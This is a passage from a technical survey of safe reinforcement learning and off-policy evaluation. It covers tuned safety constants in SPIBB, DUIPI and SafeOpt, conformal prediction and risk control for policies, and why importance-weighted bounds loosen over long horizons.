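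The test problem was Wet Chicken, in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but returns to the start if it goes over. It has 25 states and five actions, and returns range from 0 to 80, so G is 40 after centring. The corrected algorithm performed best with ε = 1 and δ = 1. Even with a smaller δ, an ε of 1 would permit a loss of 800, which is ten times the range of returns.

A budget of 0.01 reduces the permitted loss to 8. The baseline was worth 29.5, so the guarantee was 21.5. Over 10,000 repetitions, the worst 1% of policies learned from 10,000 steps of data averaged 29.7, about the same as the baseline. The worst 1% learned from a million steps averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with an error term that uses the sample variance. The guarantee held in every run, so useful bounds were possible here, but the policy didn't improve much until there were about 8,000 steps of data per state-action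 pair.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Pessimistic offline learning lowers the estimated value of uncertain actions instead of restricting the policy. The algorithm subtracts a constant times an uncertainty term and then optimises as usual. RaMDP, a method from Petrik and colleagues, reduces the reward by κ/√n for a state-action pair with n records. Laroche and colleagues calculated that theory required a κ of about 100 on their grid, but the value that worked was 0.003, more than 30,000 times smaller.

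The constant's usable range was narrow. At 0.002 the method behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 the policy avoided the goal. On the random worlds, 0.003 was often unsafe when data were scarce or the baseline was good. Scholl and colleagues chose 0.05 for their random worlds and 2 for Wet Chicken, where rewards are larger.

DUIPI, another pessimistic method, subtracts ξ times an estimated standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed, a 99% lower bound needs ξ = 2.33. Scholl and colleagues got the best performance with ξ = 0.1 on random worlds and ξ = 0.5 on Wet Chicken, which correspond to confidence levels of 54% and 69%.

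| Method and constant | Tuned for random worlds | Tuned for Wet Chicken | Needed for a useful bound on Wet Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, threshold N | 10 | 7 | 1.8 million |
| Corrected Soft-SPIBB, budget ε | 2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| DUIPI, multiplier ξ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.33 |

(From Scholl and colleagues. For the first two methods, a useful bound permits a loss of at most 8; for DUIPI, it holds with 99% confidence.)

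With the larger multiplier and a million steps, DUIPI gave a lower bound of 37.6, and its worst 1% of policies averaged 38.0. The bound is tight but approximate, because DUIPI assumes normal errors and ignores correlations between the estimates for different pairs. The penalty methods generally had better averages in these experiments, while the methods that restrict the policy did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially with little data.

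### The scaling factor in safe Bayesian optimisation

Engineers face a similar choice when they tune a controller on a real machine. Each trial runs the machine with new settings and must keep performance above a safety threshold h. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This statistical model gives a predicted performance μ and a standard deviation σ for every setting, including untried ones. SafeOpt uses μ − βσ as a lower bound on performance and tries only settings whose lower bound is above h.

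The theory gives a scaling factor β for which all these bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. In a modern form it is

β = B + (R/√λ) × √( 2 ln( det(I + K/λ) / δ ) ).

Here R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance in the model, I is the identity matrix, and K is the matrix of similarities between the tried settings. B is an upper limit on the unknown performance function's norm, a measure of how large the function is and how sharply it varies.

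Fiedler, Menn and colleagues found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that published implementations had replaced the theoretical value of β with a fixed guess, such as 2, 3 or 4. The older theoretical values were often so large that the algorithm could not try anything new. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe wrote in a 2025 summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, that all earlier implementations they knew of used such guesses, usually 2.

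Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect by generating 100 functions, each with a norm of exactly 10, and running each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function. Each run had 20 trials.

| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with an unsafe trial | The same, on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Theoretical β, norm limit B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
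| Theoretical β, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Theoretical β, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

(Performance is relative to the best possible, measured from the safety threshold.)

The correct bound prevented every unsafe trial but left three runs in ten unable to start. It also required the norm. Fiedler and colleagues say engineers have no known way to bound the norm from what they normally know about a machine. *PACSBO* (2024) therefore estimates it from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) goes further and proves a safety guarantee for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm.

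Fiedler and colleagues' algorithm, LoSBO, removes β from the safety rule. It assumes that performance changes by at most L per unit of distance between settings and that measurement noise is at most E. If a trial at one setting gives the result y, another setting at distance d is safe when y − E − L × d ≥ h. The Gaussian process only helps to choose among the safe settings, so a bad β can waste trials but cannot make one unsafe. The guarantee still depends on L and E. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function and added 10%, which no engineer could do with a real machine.

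### Safe in repeated trials, unproved on a new problem

The main argument for tuning is how the algorithms behave in experiments. On the grid, the relaxed SPIBB variant's average over its worst 1% of runs was above the baseline's value, so fewer than 1% of its runs can have fallen below the baseline. The theorem for the original version gave a bound on the loss that was larger than any policy could lose. The robust alternative would have returned the baseline every time if its safety test had been left in place.

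The objection is that these results come from benchmark problems, which a new problem may not resemble. Guessing 2 for β led to an unsafe trial in about 4% of runs overall but in 29% on one function, and a user cannot know in advance which kind of function they have. Tuning also requires measuring the learned policies' true performance. Laroche and colleagues did this in the true environment, which was harmless only because that environment was simulated. Fiedler and colleagues point out that requiring every trial to be safe rules out a tuning phase.

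The objection is stronger for some constants than for others. SPIBB's threshold N is a count, so it does not depend on the scale of the rewards, and values between about 5 and 20 worked on all the benchmarks. A cautious user can also raise N, which moves the new policy towards the baseline. Raising RaMDP's penalty does not move the policy towards the baseline, and can make it avoid the goal. In safe Bayesian optimisation, if β is too small, a single trial can damage a machine.

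For learned policies, the held-out test of Thomas and colleagues can separate safety from tuning much as LoSBO does. A user could tune SPIBB freely on one part of the logs and apply an exact bound to the rest. Copying the baseline helps keep this bound tight, because a copied action has a probability ratio of 1. But action 3 in the four-action example has a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and such ratios multiply over an episode, which can loosen the bound.

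## The view that single outcomes or average risk should be bounded, with conformal methods

A policy's value is hard to bound tightly partly because it is an average, which a rare, extreme return can change a lot. Supporters of conformal methods bound other quantities. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, gives limits for the return of one future episode. Conformal risk control limits the average harm over both future cases and the data sets an evaluator might have drawn.

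Both methods assume that the data and the future case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent episodes of one policy in a stable environment are exchangeable, whatever the distribution of returns.

### Ranking 99 returns

Suppose an evaluator has 99 returns from a policy, called the calibration returns, and runs one more episode. The new return is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. It falls below the fifth smallest calibration return only if it is one of the five lowest of the 100, which has a probability of 5%. So it is at least as high as that calibration return with probability at least 95%.

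This argument doesn't use the range of the returns, the number of states or the horizon. A 95% bound needs at least 19 returns, and with exactly 19 the bound is the smallest return.

Split conformal prediction extends the idea to intervals that depend on the starting state. The evaluator fits a model to one part of the data, then scores how badly the model predicts the return of each episode in the other part. With n scores, the threshold is the kth smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. The interval for a new episode consists of all returns whose score would not exceed the threshold. It contains the actual return with probability at least 1 − α, and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if there are no ties. The interval remains valid even if the model is poor, but it will be wide.

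None of this bounds the policy's value. Suppose a policy has a return of 1 in 97% of episodes and −1,000 in the rest. Its value is about −29, but in 82% of calibration sets the fifth smallest of 99 returns is 1. That is a correct lower bound for the next return, but using it as a lower bound on the policy's value would be disastrous.

### What the 95% averages over

The 95% is also an average over calibration sets. With continuous returns, the share of future returns above the fifth smallest of 99 calibration returns follows a Beta distribution across calibration sets, with parameters 95 and 5, a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. The share is below 95% in about 44% of calibration sets. Earlier bounds kept the failure probability δ separate from the risk tolerance α, but here a single probability covers the randomness in both the data and the policy's future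 run.

An evaluator who wants to separate them again can use a lower-ranked return as the bound. The kth smallest return is too high a bound if fewer than k of the 99 calibration returns came from the lowest 5% of the distribution. Under the binomial formula, the probability of this is 44% for k = 5, 12% for k = 3 and 3.9% for k = 2. So with 95% confidence over the draw of the data, at least 95% of future returns exceed the second smallest. This stronger statement needs at least 59 returns instead of 19. With 999 returns, the evaluator would use the 39th smallest instead of the 50th.

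Conformal bounds don't use the range of the returns because they bound a quantile instead of a mean. Weakening the guarantee to an average isn't the reason, since the high-confidence version doesn't use the range either.

### Reweighting for a new policy

Calibration episodes from one policy are not exchangeable with an episode from another. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to correct for a known change in distribution with importance weights. In the ranking, calibration score i then counts for

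wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w)

instead of 1/(n + 1), where w is the weight of the new episode. The remaining share, w/(w₁ + … + wₙ + w), goes to the worst possible score, because nobody knows the new score yet.

If that remaining share exceeds α, the interval is unbounded. Calibration weights average about 1, so their sum is about n, and a 95% interval is finite only if n is at least about 19 times w. With 99 episodes, a weight above about 5.2 makes the interval unbounded.

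Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, applied this to problems with one decision per case, such as which website to recommend to a user. They divide the outcome's probability under the evaluation policy by its probability under the behaviour policy, instead of using the action's probabilities. This ratio averages the importance weights of all the actions that could have led to the outcome, so it varies less than those weights do. The same method works for whole episodes, with the return as the outcome. In the coin-tossing cart's logs, the importance weights for the cautious cart are as high as 8, but the outcome weights are 1.05 for a return of 1 and 0.74 for a return of 0.

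The evaluator doesn't know the outcome weights, because they depend on the environment. If they were known, multiplying the coin-tossing cart's 83% delivery rate by 1.05 would give the cautious cart's value without a conformal method. Taufiq and colleagues estimate the weights from separate data, using a model of how actions lead to outcomes. The guaranteed interval coverage then falls by half the average absolute error of the weights. An average error of 0.2 would reduce a 90% guarantee to 80%, and the size of the error is unknown. For this kind of problem, *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) further requires that nothing unrecorded affects both the choice of action and the outcome, and that the behaviour policy gives every action at least some minimum probability.

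In a simulation with four actions and 5,000 calibration records, Taufiq and colleagues built 90% intervals for policies that differed more and more from the behaviour policy.

| Method | Interval coverage, same policy | Interval coverage, largest change | Average width, same policy | Average width, largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, estimated weights | 90% | 91% | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Conformal, true weights | 90% | 90% | 8.9 | 9.6 |
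| Conformal, no weights | 90% | 85% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Outcome model alone | 90% | 87% | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Importance-weighted quantiles | 89% | 94% | 24.1 | 43.1 |

(Averages over 10 runs, from Taufiq and colleagues.)

The weighted intervals kept their coverage and became only about 10% wider. They have an advantage over importance-weighted quantiles partly because they use the context, while the quantile method gives every case the same interval. On real website-recommendation data, the weighted method's coverage stayed between 89% and 91% for five policies. Omitting the weights there raised coverage to 96% at the largest change instead of lowering it, so a user can't assume that the error from omitting them will be on the safe side.

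The coverage of these intervals is also an average over contexts, so 90% coverage overall can include much lower coverage for a small group of users. Taufiq and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for each group that matters. They left open how to get a guarantee for a single calibration set when the policy changes. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) addresses that problem.

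### Returns over many steps

In *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023) extended the method to episodes with several steps. For each starting state and return, they add up the probabilities of all the episodes that produce that return. The weight is the total under the evaluation policy divided by the total under the behaviour policy.

Foffano and colleagues also changed the score, which usually centres the interval on the behaviour policy's returns. If those run from 40 to 60 and the evaluation policy's returns run from 70 to 90, an interval centred on 50 has to stretch from 10 to 90. They set separate thresholds for the two ends, each with an error probability of α/2, so the lower end can move up to about 70. In an inventory-control simulation, their intervals were shorter than those of existing methods at the same confidence level.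 They call the target the policy's value, but they calibrate on the returns of single episodes, so the intervals are for a single episode's return.

Importance weights are harder to estimate when episodes are long. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, therefore use only the first k observed rewards and draw the rest of each return at random from a learned distribution. The weight then covers k steps instead of the whole episode. In one two-state test, the largest ratio per step was 1.5, so the weight is at most 7.6 over five steps but could reach about 190,000 over the full 30.

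With 400 logged episodes, the 90% conformal intervals covered close to 90% of returns for every k from 1 to 5, but became wider as k increased. Intervals taken directly from the learned distribution covered fewer returns. The conformal guarantee is only approximate, because it holds in the limit of unlimited data and loosens with errors in the weights and in the learned distribution. Using more observed rewards slowly reduces the error term from the learned distribution. At the discount factor used, 0.8, going from one reward to five reduces this term by 36%.

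### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, extends the ranking argument from missed predictions to any bounded loss. It needs a setting that the user can make stricter. Suppose the hospital fits its cart with a detector that halts the cart when the estimated danger exceeds a threshold. For each of 99 recorded crossings, the hospital works out whether the cart would have hit someone at each possible threshold. It then chooses the least strict threshold for which

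(recorded collisions + 1) / 100 ≤ α.

Adding 1 counts the next crossing as a collision, since its outcome is unknown. With α = 5%, the chosen threshold may leave up to four collisions in the records. The expected loss on the next crossing is then at most α, again on average over calibration sets.

The proof requires that a stricter setting never increase the loss in any single case. The loss for a detector that only halts the cart meets this condition, but many other losses don't. Suppose a program filters false claims out of a medical answer, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. If one of three claims is false and a stricter filter removes a true one, the loss rises from a third to a half.

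*Conformal Policy Control* handles such losses by searching from the safest setting towards the most permissive and stopping before the first one whose estimated risk is too high. The guaranteed limit on risk is slightly above α, by an amount that depends on how sharply the loss can change with the setting and how much the chosen setting changes when one calibration record is replaced by another.

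### Capping the new policy

The paper's main method, also called conformal policy control, applies this search to the policy itself. The user supplies a safe policy whose average loss is at most α, data from running it, and a new policy that promises more reward but has not been tested. The method then makes a compromise between the two policies. It gives each action a probability proportional to

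min( new probability, β × safe probability ),

and rescales these numbers to add up to 1. A very small cap β gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

For example, the careful cart goes at a busy corridor 2% of the time, and going causes a collision one time in ten. Suppose a new policy would go 99% of the time, and the hospital accepts collisions in 3% of decisions at a busy corridor. With β = 0.125, the number for going is capped at 0.125 × 0.02 = 0.0025, while the number for waiting stays at 0.01. After rescaling, the cart goes with probability 0.0025/0.0125 = 0.2. The rescaling makes this ten times the safe policy's probability, even though β is below 1.

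To choose β, the method tries values in increasing order. For each one, it reweights the losses in the safe policy's data by the ratio of the capped policy's probabilities to the safe policy's, then adds an imaginary record with the largest possible weight and loss. Suppose the careful cart's log has 1,000 decisions at a busy corridor, and the cart chose to go in 20 of them and collided twice. At β = 0.125, each collision has a weight of 10 and all the weights add up to 1,000. The estimated risk is (2 × 10 + 10)/(1,000 + 10), or 2.97%, which is just inside the 3% limit and above the true rate of 2%.

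Rescaling is easy with two actions but impossible when an action is a whole sentence from a language model, because there are too many possible sentences to sum over. Rejection sampling avoids the sum by drawing an action from the new policy and accepting it with probability min(1, β × safe probability/new probability), drawing again after each rejection. It can also draw from the safe policy with a different acceptance rule, which is faster when β is small. In the cart example, this takes about 10 attempts per accepted action, compared with 80 when drawing from the new policy. Because the cap is applied as actions are drawn, it can regulate a policy that someone else trained, and the user can change α without retraining.

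The theorem limits the expected loss to

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration record replaces another. With B = 1 and α = 0.2, an average change of 10% adds 0.08 to the limit. Logs with few harmful records can be unstable in this sense. If the cart's log contained only one collision, replacing it with a harmless record would raise the largest acceptable β from 0.22 to 0.81.

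The theorem also assumes exact weights. After several rounds of improvement, the data come from several policies, and the exact weights involve every possible ordering of the records. The published algorithm instead treats the past policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from a sample, and the theorem does not cover either approximation.

### The three experiments

The medical experiment tests the generalised risk control without a policy cap. It splits GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to about 4,850 health questions into separate claims, and a filter removes the claims in which the model has little confidence. The loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false, as judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo against reference answers. The average loss over 25 random splits stayed at or below the limit for all 20 limits tested, from 0.5% to 10%. The filter kept at least as many true claims as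 the alternatives, and often many more. One alternative, Learn Then Test, was more conservative because it uses concentration inequalities to make the limit hold with high probability.

In the second experiment, a program chose which records to label next to improve a prediction model. The data covered robot-arm movements, aerofoil noise and medical spending. An artificial rule made some records infeasible, and the limit on choosing them was 20%. The capped policy stayed within this limit while the model's error fell, and on some data sets the error fell further than without the cap. Each run started with 48 labelled records, about ten of which were used for calibration. Such a small set can't support a strict limit, because the imaginary record alone adds 1/11, or 9%, to the estimated risk even when the policy doesn't change.

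The third experiment used a language model with 14 million parameters to propose strings of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for designing proteins. Twenty rounds of training made the model better at the task but more likely to propose infeasible strings. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals became infeasible. The cap let the user control this share, and limits above 60% led to slightly better final designs, probably because the program wasted fewer evaluations. In an additional test on a two-dimensional problem, the capped method kept violations below a 40% limit at three settings where the uncapped method exceeded it.

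The two main experiments with a capped policy used limits of 20% or more, and the worst result of a violation was a noisy label or a wasted evaluation. They show that the cap responds to the user's limit, but not how much improvement it would allow at the limits of 1% or 0.1% that a serious harm would require.

### Harm to individuals and verdicts on whole policies

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) uses conformal methods to decide whom to treat, while limiting the probability that the next person receives the treatment and does worse than without it. A rule that maximises the average effect would treat everyone in a group where the treatment helps 60% and harms the other 40% by the same amount, because the average effect is positive.

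No data set shows this harm directly, because nobody is both treated and untreated. With yes-or-no outcomes, however, harm can be ruled out for people who did well with the treatment and for people who did badly without it, since they could not have done worse. The method uses these observable proxies to compute a conformal p-value for each new person and treats only people whose p-value is at most α. In randomised experiments, the guarantee holds for any sample size and needs no model of outcomes. In observational data, the weights have to be estimated, so the guarantee is approximate.

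The limit applies to everyone who arrives, not only to those treated. If α is 5% and the rule treats 10% of people, up to half of those treated could be harmed. Jin and Egami acknowledge that treating a random 5% of people would also satisfy the guarantee, so its usefulness depends on how well the p-values identify people who will benefit.

*DEPLOY-RL*, by Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), treats whole policies as the exchangeable cases. It uses stress tests on 500 calibration policies to derive a rule that deploys a new policy, rejects it, or abstains and uses a conventional controller instead. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, the rule deployed or rejected 88.6% of policies. Of those it deployed, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. The unsafe share rose to 19.4% when operating conditions differed from the stated ones by 30%. The theorem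 guarantees that the probability of a policy being both unsafe and deployed is at most 10%, on average over policies. If fewer than 10% of the policies that engineers submit are unsafe, deploying all of them would meet this guarantee.

### How much looseness remains

Limiting the average loss is weaker than limiting the loss with probability 1 − δ, and the cart example shows how much weaker. Suppose again that the log contains 20 decisions to go at a busy corridor and that the hospital accepts a 3% collision rate. The number of collisions among the 20 varies by chance and determines how often each method lets the cart go. The high-confidence method sets this frequency by dividing the 3% by Clopper and Pearson's 95% upper limit on the collision rate when going.

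| Collisions in the log | Probability of such a log | Probability of going, conformal cap | True collision rate | Probability of going, 95% confidence | True collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.62 | 6.2% | 0.22 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.30 | 3.0% | 0.14 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 29% | 0.20 | 2.0% | 0.11 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 19% | 0.15 | 1.5% | 0.09 | 0.9% |

(Calculated for 1,000 logged decisions; the remaining 13% of logs contain four or more collisions.)

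The conformal cap meets its guarantee, since the collision rate averages about 2.6% over all possible logs. But one hospital in eight would have a log without collisions and run a cart that hits people at twice the accepted rate. The high-confidence rule avoids this by letting the cart go only about a third to three-fifths as often.

*Conformal Policy Control* defends average guarantees as natural for deciding whether a policy is safe to deploy across a population. Averaging over the people served fits that decision, but averaging over calibration sets fits it less well, because everyone served by one deployed policy depends on the same calibration set. Averaging over calibration sets is more meaningful for a company that calibrates hundreds of separate policies and cares about their total harm than for a hospital with only one log.

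Conformal methods also restrict how far a new policy can move from the behaviour policy. Even if the log contains no harm, the imaginary record limits the largest weight to about αn/(1 − α) when the largest possible loss is 1. With 1,000 records, no action can become more than 31 times as likely as under the safe policy at α = 3%, or more than 10 times as likely at α = 1%. A factor of 31 leaves plenty of room for a single decision, but if the weight covers an episode of 20 steps, the probability of the chosen action can rise by only about 19% per step on average.

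## Whether long horizons must make the bounds loose

When the data come from another policy, every bound discussed so far loosens as episodes get longer. Some of this looseness comes from proofs and estimators that use the logs poorly, and better proofs and estimators remove it. The rest comes from the problem itself, because the logs may not contain enough information to determine the policy's value. Running the policy avoids this difficulty because Hoeffding's margin for returns between 0 and 1 does not depend on the horizon.

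### One matching episode in a million

Suppose a policy takes a fixed sequence of ten actions, and the logs come from a policy that picks one of two actions at random at every step. On average, one logged episode in 1,024 (2¹⁰) follows the sequence, and all the others have an importance weight of zero. With four actions to choose from at each step, about one episode in a million follows it.

With four actions and 100,000 logged episodes, there is a 91% chance that no episode matches the policy's complete action sequence. Suppose two worlds differ only in the return that follows this sequence, which is 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. Data sets without a match look the same in both. In the second world, a valid 95% lower bound can exceed zero in at most 5% of data sets. In the first, it can therefore exceed zero in at most 5% + 9% = 14% of data sets, even though the policy always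 succeeds. This limit applies to every method, so a better concentration inequality can't raise it.

### How fast the weights degrade

In this example, with A actions and H steps, the weight is Aᴴ with probability 1/Aᴴ and otherwise zero. Its mean is 1 and its mean square is Aᴴ, so its variance is Aᴴ − 1.

When the policies differ less, the variance of the importance weight can still grow exponentially with the horizon H, but more slowly. Let m be the mean square of the probability ratio at a single step. The mean ratio is 1, so m is 1 plus the ratio's variance, and it exceeds 1 whenever the policies differ. If the ratios at different steps are independent, the mean square of their product is the product of their mean squares, mᴴ, so the weight has variance mᴴ − 1. Without independence, the variance is still at least mᴴ − 1 if the mean square is at least m in every state.

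The effective sample size is the number of episodes run under the evaluation policy that would give roughly the same precision. For n logged episodes, it is about n/mᴴ.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gave this exponential growth its usual name, the "curse of horizon", and illustrated it with positions arranged in a circle. If the behaviour policy moves clockwise with probability 0.6 and the evaluation policy with probability 0.4, m is only 1.17.

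| Steps | Effective sample size of a million episodes, circle | The same, fixed sequence with two actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 214,000 | 977 |
| 20 | 46,000 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 450 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 0.2 | 10⁻²⁴ |

(Calculated from n/mᴴ, with m = 1.17 for the circle and m = 2 for the fixed sequence.)

An evaluator would normally estimate the effective sample size from the logs, as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. This estimate can never fall below 1, so it hides the worst cases. On the circle with 100 steps, over half the total weight belongs to episodes with at least 60 anticlockwise moves, which occur about once in 24,000 logged episodes. A log of 1,000 episodes will probably contain none of them. Liu and colleagues prove that the error also grows exponentially on the circle for weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights.

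### Weighting each reward only by the steps before it

The simplest remedy is the per-decision weight from Thomas's dissertation, which multiplies each reward by only the ratios up to that step. It adds no bias and needs no new assumption. In the fixed-sequence example with two actions, half of the logged episodes provide evidence about the first reward, but only one in 1,024 provides evidence about the tenth.

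With per-decision weights, the standard deviation of the reward term t steps ahead grows at most like (γ√m)ᵗ, so discounting keeps the total variance bounded for any horizon if γ√m is below 1. For the two policies on the circle, γ must be below about 0.926, which limits the effective horizon to 13 or 14 steps. Per-decision weights make no difference if the whole return arrives at the end of the episode.

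### What a doubly robust estimator can and cannot remove

Jiang and Li's doubly robust estimator starts from a model's predictions and uses the weighted data only to correct them. Their variance formula has contributions from random state transitions, random rewards and errors in the model's action values, and it multiplies all three by squared importance ratios at later steps. A perfect model removes only the contribution from its own errors. This leaves hardly any variance in a deterministic environment, but the variance still grows exponentially with the horizon if transitions or rewards late in the episode are random.

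Jiang and Li tested the doubly robust estimator on a mountain car task with up to 100 steps and a random behaviour policy. The algorithm chose the candidate policy with the highest estimate minus a multiple of the estimate's standard error. It found much better policies with doubly robust estimates than with importance sampling, under which it rejected any policy far from the behaviour policy. Jiang and Li then supplied bad candidates to check whether doubly robust estimates made the algorithm less safe. With 5,000 episodes and the same multiple, the doubly robust version was at least as safe as the importance sampling version.

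That experiment used approximate intervals. An exact bound gains less, because the range in Hoeffding's inequality still has to include the largest possible product of ratios.

Jiang and Li also proved that, without more assumptions, the remaining variance is unavoidable. They consider a tree, in which every history of observations and actions counts as a separate state and two histories never lead to the same one. For any unbiased estimator, the variance from one episode is then at least

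sum over steps t of E[ (product of the ratios before step t)² × variance of the value of the state at step t ].

The doubly robust estimator with a perfect model achieves this bound exactly. In the fixed-sequence example, if the final reward is the environment's only source of randomness, the bound is Aᴴ times the variance of that reward. With two actions and ten steps, about 102,400 random episodes then give an estimate as precise as 100 runs of the policy. The theorem covers only unbiased estimators, but Liu and colleagues cite proofs that the worst-case error of any estimator depends exponentially on the horizon.

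Treating a learned model of the transitions as exact removes more variance. Jiang and Li show that this adds a bias of at most ε × V × H when rewards are not discounted, where ε is the largest L1 error in the transition probabilities and V is the largest predicted value. On simulated charity mailings with 22 steps and 12 actions, this version was the most accurate in every test. It had an advantage there because the simulator and the model used the same method to fit transitions.

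### Weighting by state visits

If the state contains everything relevant to the future, how the policy reached it no longer matters. An evaluator can then weight each step by how often the two policies visit that state, instead of weighting the whole history. The weight becomes

(visits to the state under the evaluation policy / visits under the behaviour policy) × (ratio of the action probabilities).

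On Liu and colleagues' circle, both policies visit all positions equally often in the long run, so the first factor is 1. The weight is therefore 0.67 for a clockwise move and 1.5 for an anticlockwise one, however long the episode. A clockwise move earns 1 and an anticlockwise move earns 0, so the evaluation policy's average reward is 0.4. One logged episode of 100 steps estimates this average with a standard error of about 0.03, whereas a million episodes with whole-history weights gave less information than one run of the evaluation policy.

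In most problems the visit ratio is unknown. Liu and colleagues estimate it from a balance condition: in the long run, the fraction of transitions that lead into a state must equal the fraction of time the policy spends there. They look for ratios that make the reweighted log satisfy this condition, and test the balance with many functions of the state. If those functions include the policy's true value function, the largest imbalance bounds the error in the estimated value, apart from sampling error.

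They tested the method on a taxi task with 2,000 states, a pendulum-balancing task and simulated traffic lights. On the taxi task with average rewards, the method was almost as accurate as running the evaluation policy. As the logged trajectories became longer, its error fell while importance sampling's error grew.

The method assumes that the policy settles into a long-run pattern. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) tested a task where it does not, because the transitions change over time and one state is impossible to leave. The error of the long-run weights stopped falling as data accumulated.

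Xie and colleagues estimate the distribution of states at each step instead of weighting whole histories. They start from the known distribution at step 1, use single-step ratios to estimate the distribution at step 2 under the evaluation policy, and so on to the last step. With rewards of at most 1 per step, the average squared error is at most of order H³/n for n episodes. The return can be as large as H, so rescaling it to lie between 0 and 1 divides the squared error by H² and leaves H/n. Going from 10 steps to 20 therefore doubles the number of episodes needed if the visit ratios stay the same. With whole-history weights, the number would grow by a factor of 1,024 if the evaluation policy followed a fixed sequence of actions and the data came from choosing between two actions with equal probability at each step.

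In one experiment, the behaviour policy chose between two actions with equal probability, and the evaluation policy chose them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Over 50 steps, importance sampling gives 1,024 episodes an effective sample size of about 0.0002. Xie and colleagues' method was still about as accurate as a fitted model when every state was observed. When the evaluator could observe only every other state, the fitted model failed, and their method was more accurate than importance sampling.

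### Where the exponential growth can return

Visit ratios can grow with the horizon. Suppose one of two actions is right at each step and a wrong one rules out success. The state "still on course" is visible, and the Markov assumption holds. If a random policy produced the logs, only one episode in 512 is still on course at step 10. The right policy is on course in every episode, so the visit ratio is 512, and it doubles with each further step. No estimator can avoid this growth, because the logs contain almost no records of what happens late in a successful episode.

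Jiang and Li give a second lower bound for environments where different histories can lead to the same state. It replaces the product of ratios with the ratio of state-action visit probabilities under the two policies. Averaging over the histories that lead to a state cannot raise the mean square of the weight, so this bound is never higher than the bound for the tree. The reduction is large when mistakes are recoverable, but there is no reduction if every history leads to a different state.

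*Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) describes the same division for infinite horizons. If the process can vary with time, evaluation is feasible only for policies close to the behaviour policy. If the process is Markov and its probabilities never change, a single long trajectory can be enough to evaluate a quite different policy.

### Why the errors of many steps need not add up

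Xie and colleagues' rate of H/n for scaled returns was still a factor of H above Jiang and Li's second lower bound. Xie and colleagues conjectured that no method could remove this factor when there are very many or continuous actions. *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Yin and Wang, 2020) removed it for a finite set of actions by counting transitions separately for every step. Yin and Wang's estimator is in effect a fitted model and does not need the behaviour policy's probabilities.

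A return between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. This variance includes the uncertainty that each step's transition adds, summed over the episode, so if many steps are uncertain, each can add only a little on average. The Tβ argument for model-based bounds doesn't account for this limit, because it allows every step to change the return by as much as 1.

If the evaluation policy visits no state-action pair more than C times as often as the logs do, the lower bound on the squared error is at most C/(4n), whatever the horizon. For C = 10, about 1,000 episodes can give a standard error of 0.05, whether they last 20 steps or 2,000. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* shows that regression can also reach the lowest possible variance in large samples, under the paper's assumptions about what the regression can represent.

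Yin and Wang's guarantee holds only when n exceeds a threshold that grows with H and with the rarity of the least-visited pair. The evaluator also has to know C, which depends on the unknown environment. Yin and Wang also give a high-probability error bound by splitting the data, but a hospital can't use a rate with unknown constants to determine whether its cart is worth at least 0.8.

### Intervals from the Bellman equation

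Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, construct an interval without weights or the behaviour policy's probabilities. Their method uses the Bellman equation, in which an action's value equals its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of what follows. The difference between the two sides averages zero over the recorded transitions if the value function is correct, while a wrong function usually produces a systematic error somewhere.

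The method measures these differences with a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two state-action pairs, so that errors in similar situations add up. It keeps every candidate value function whose total error is small enough to be due to chance. The lowest and highest policy values among those it keeps are the ends of the interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the interval contains the true value if the true value function is among the original candidates.

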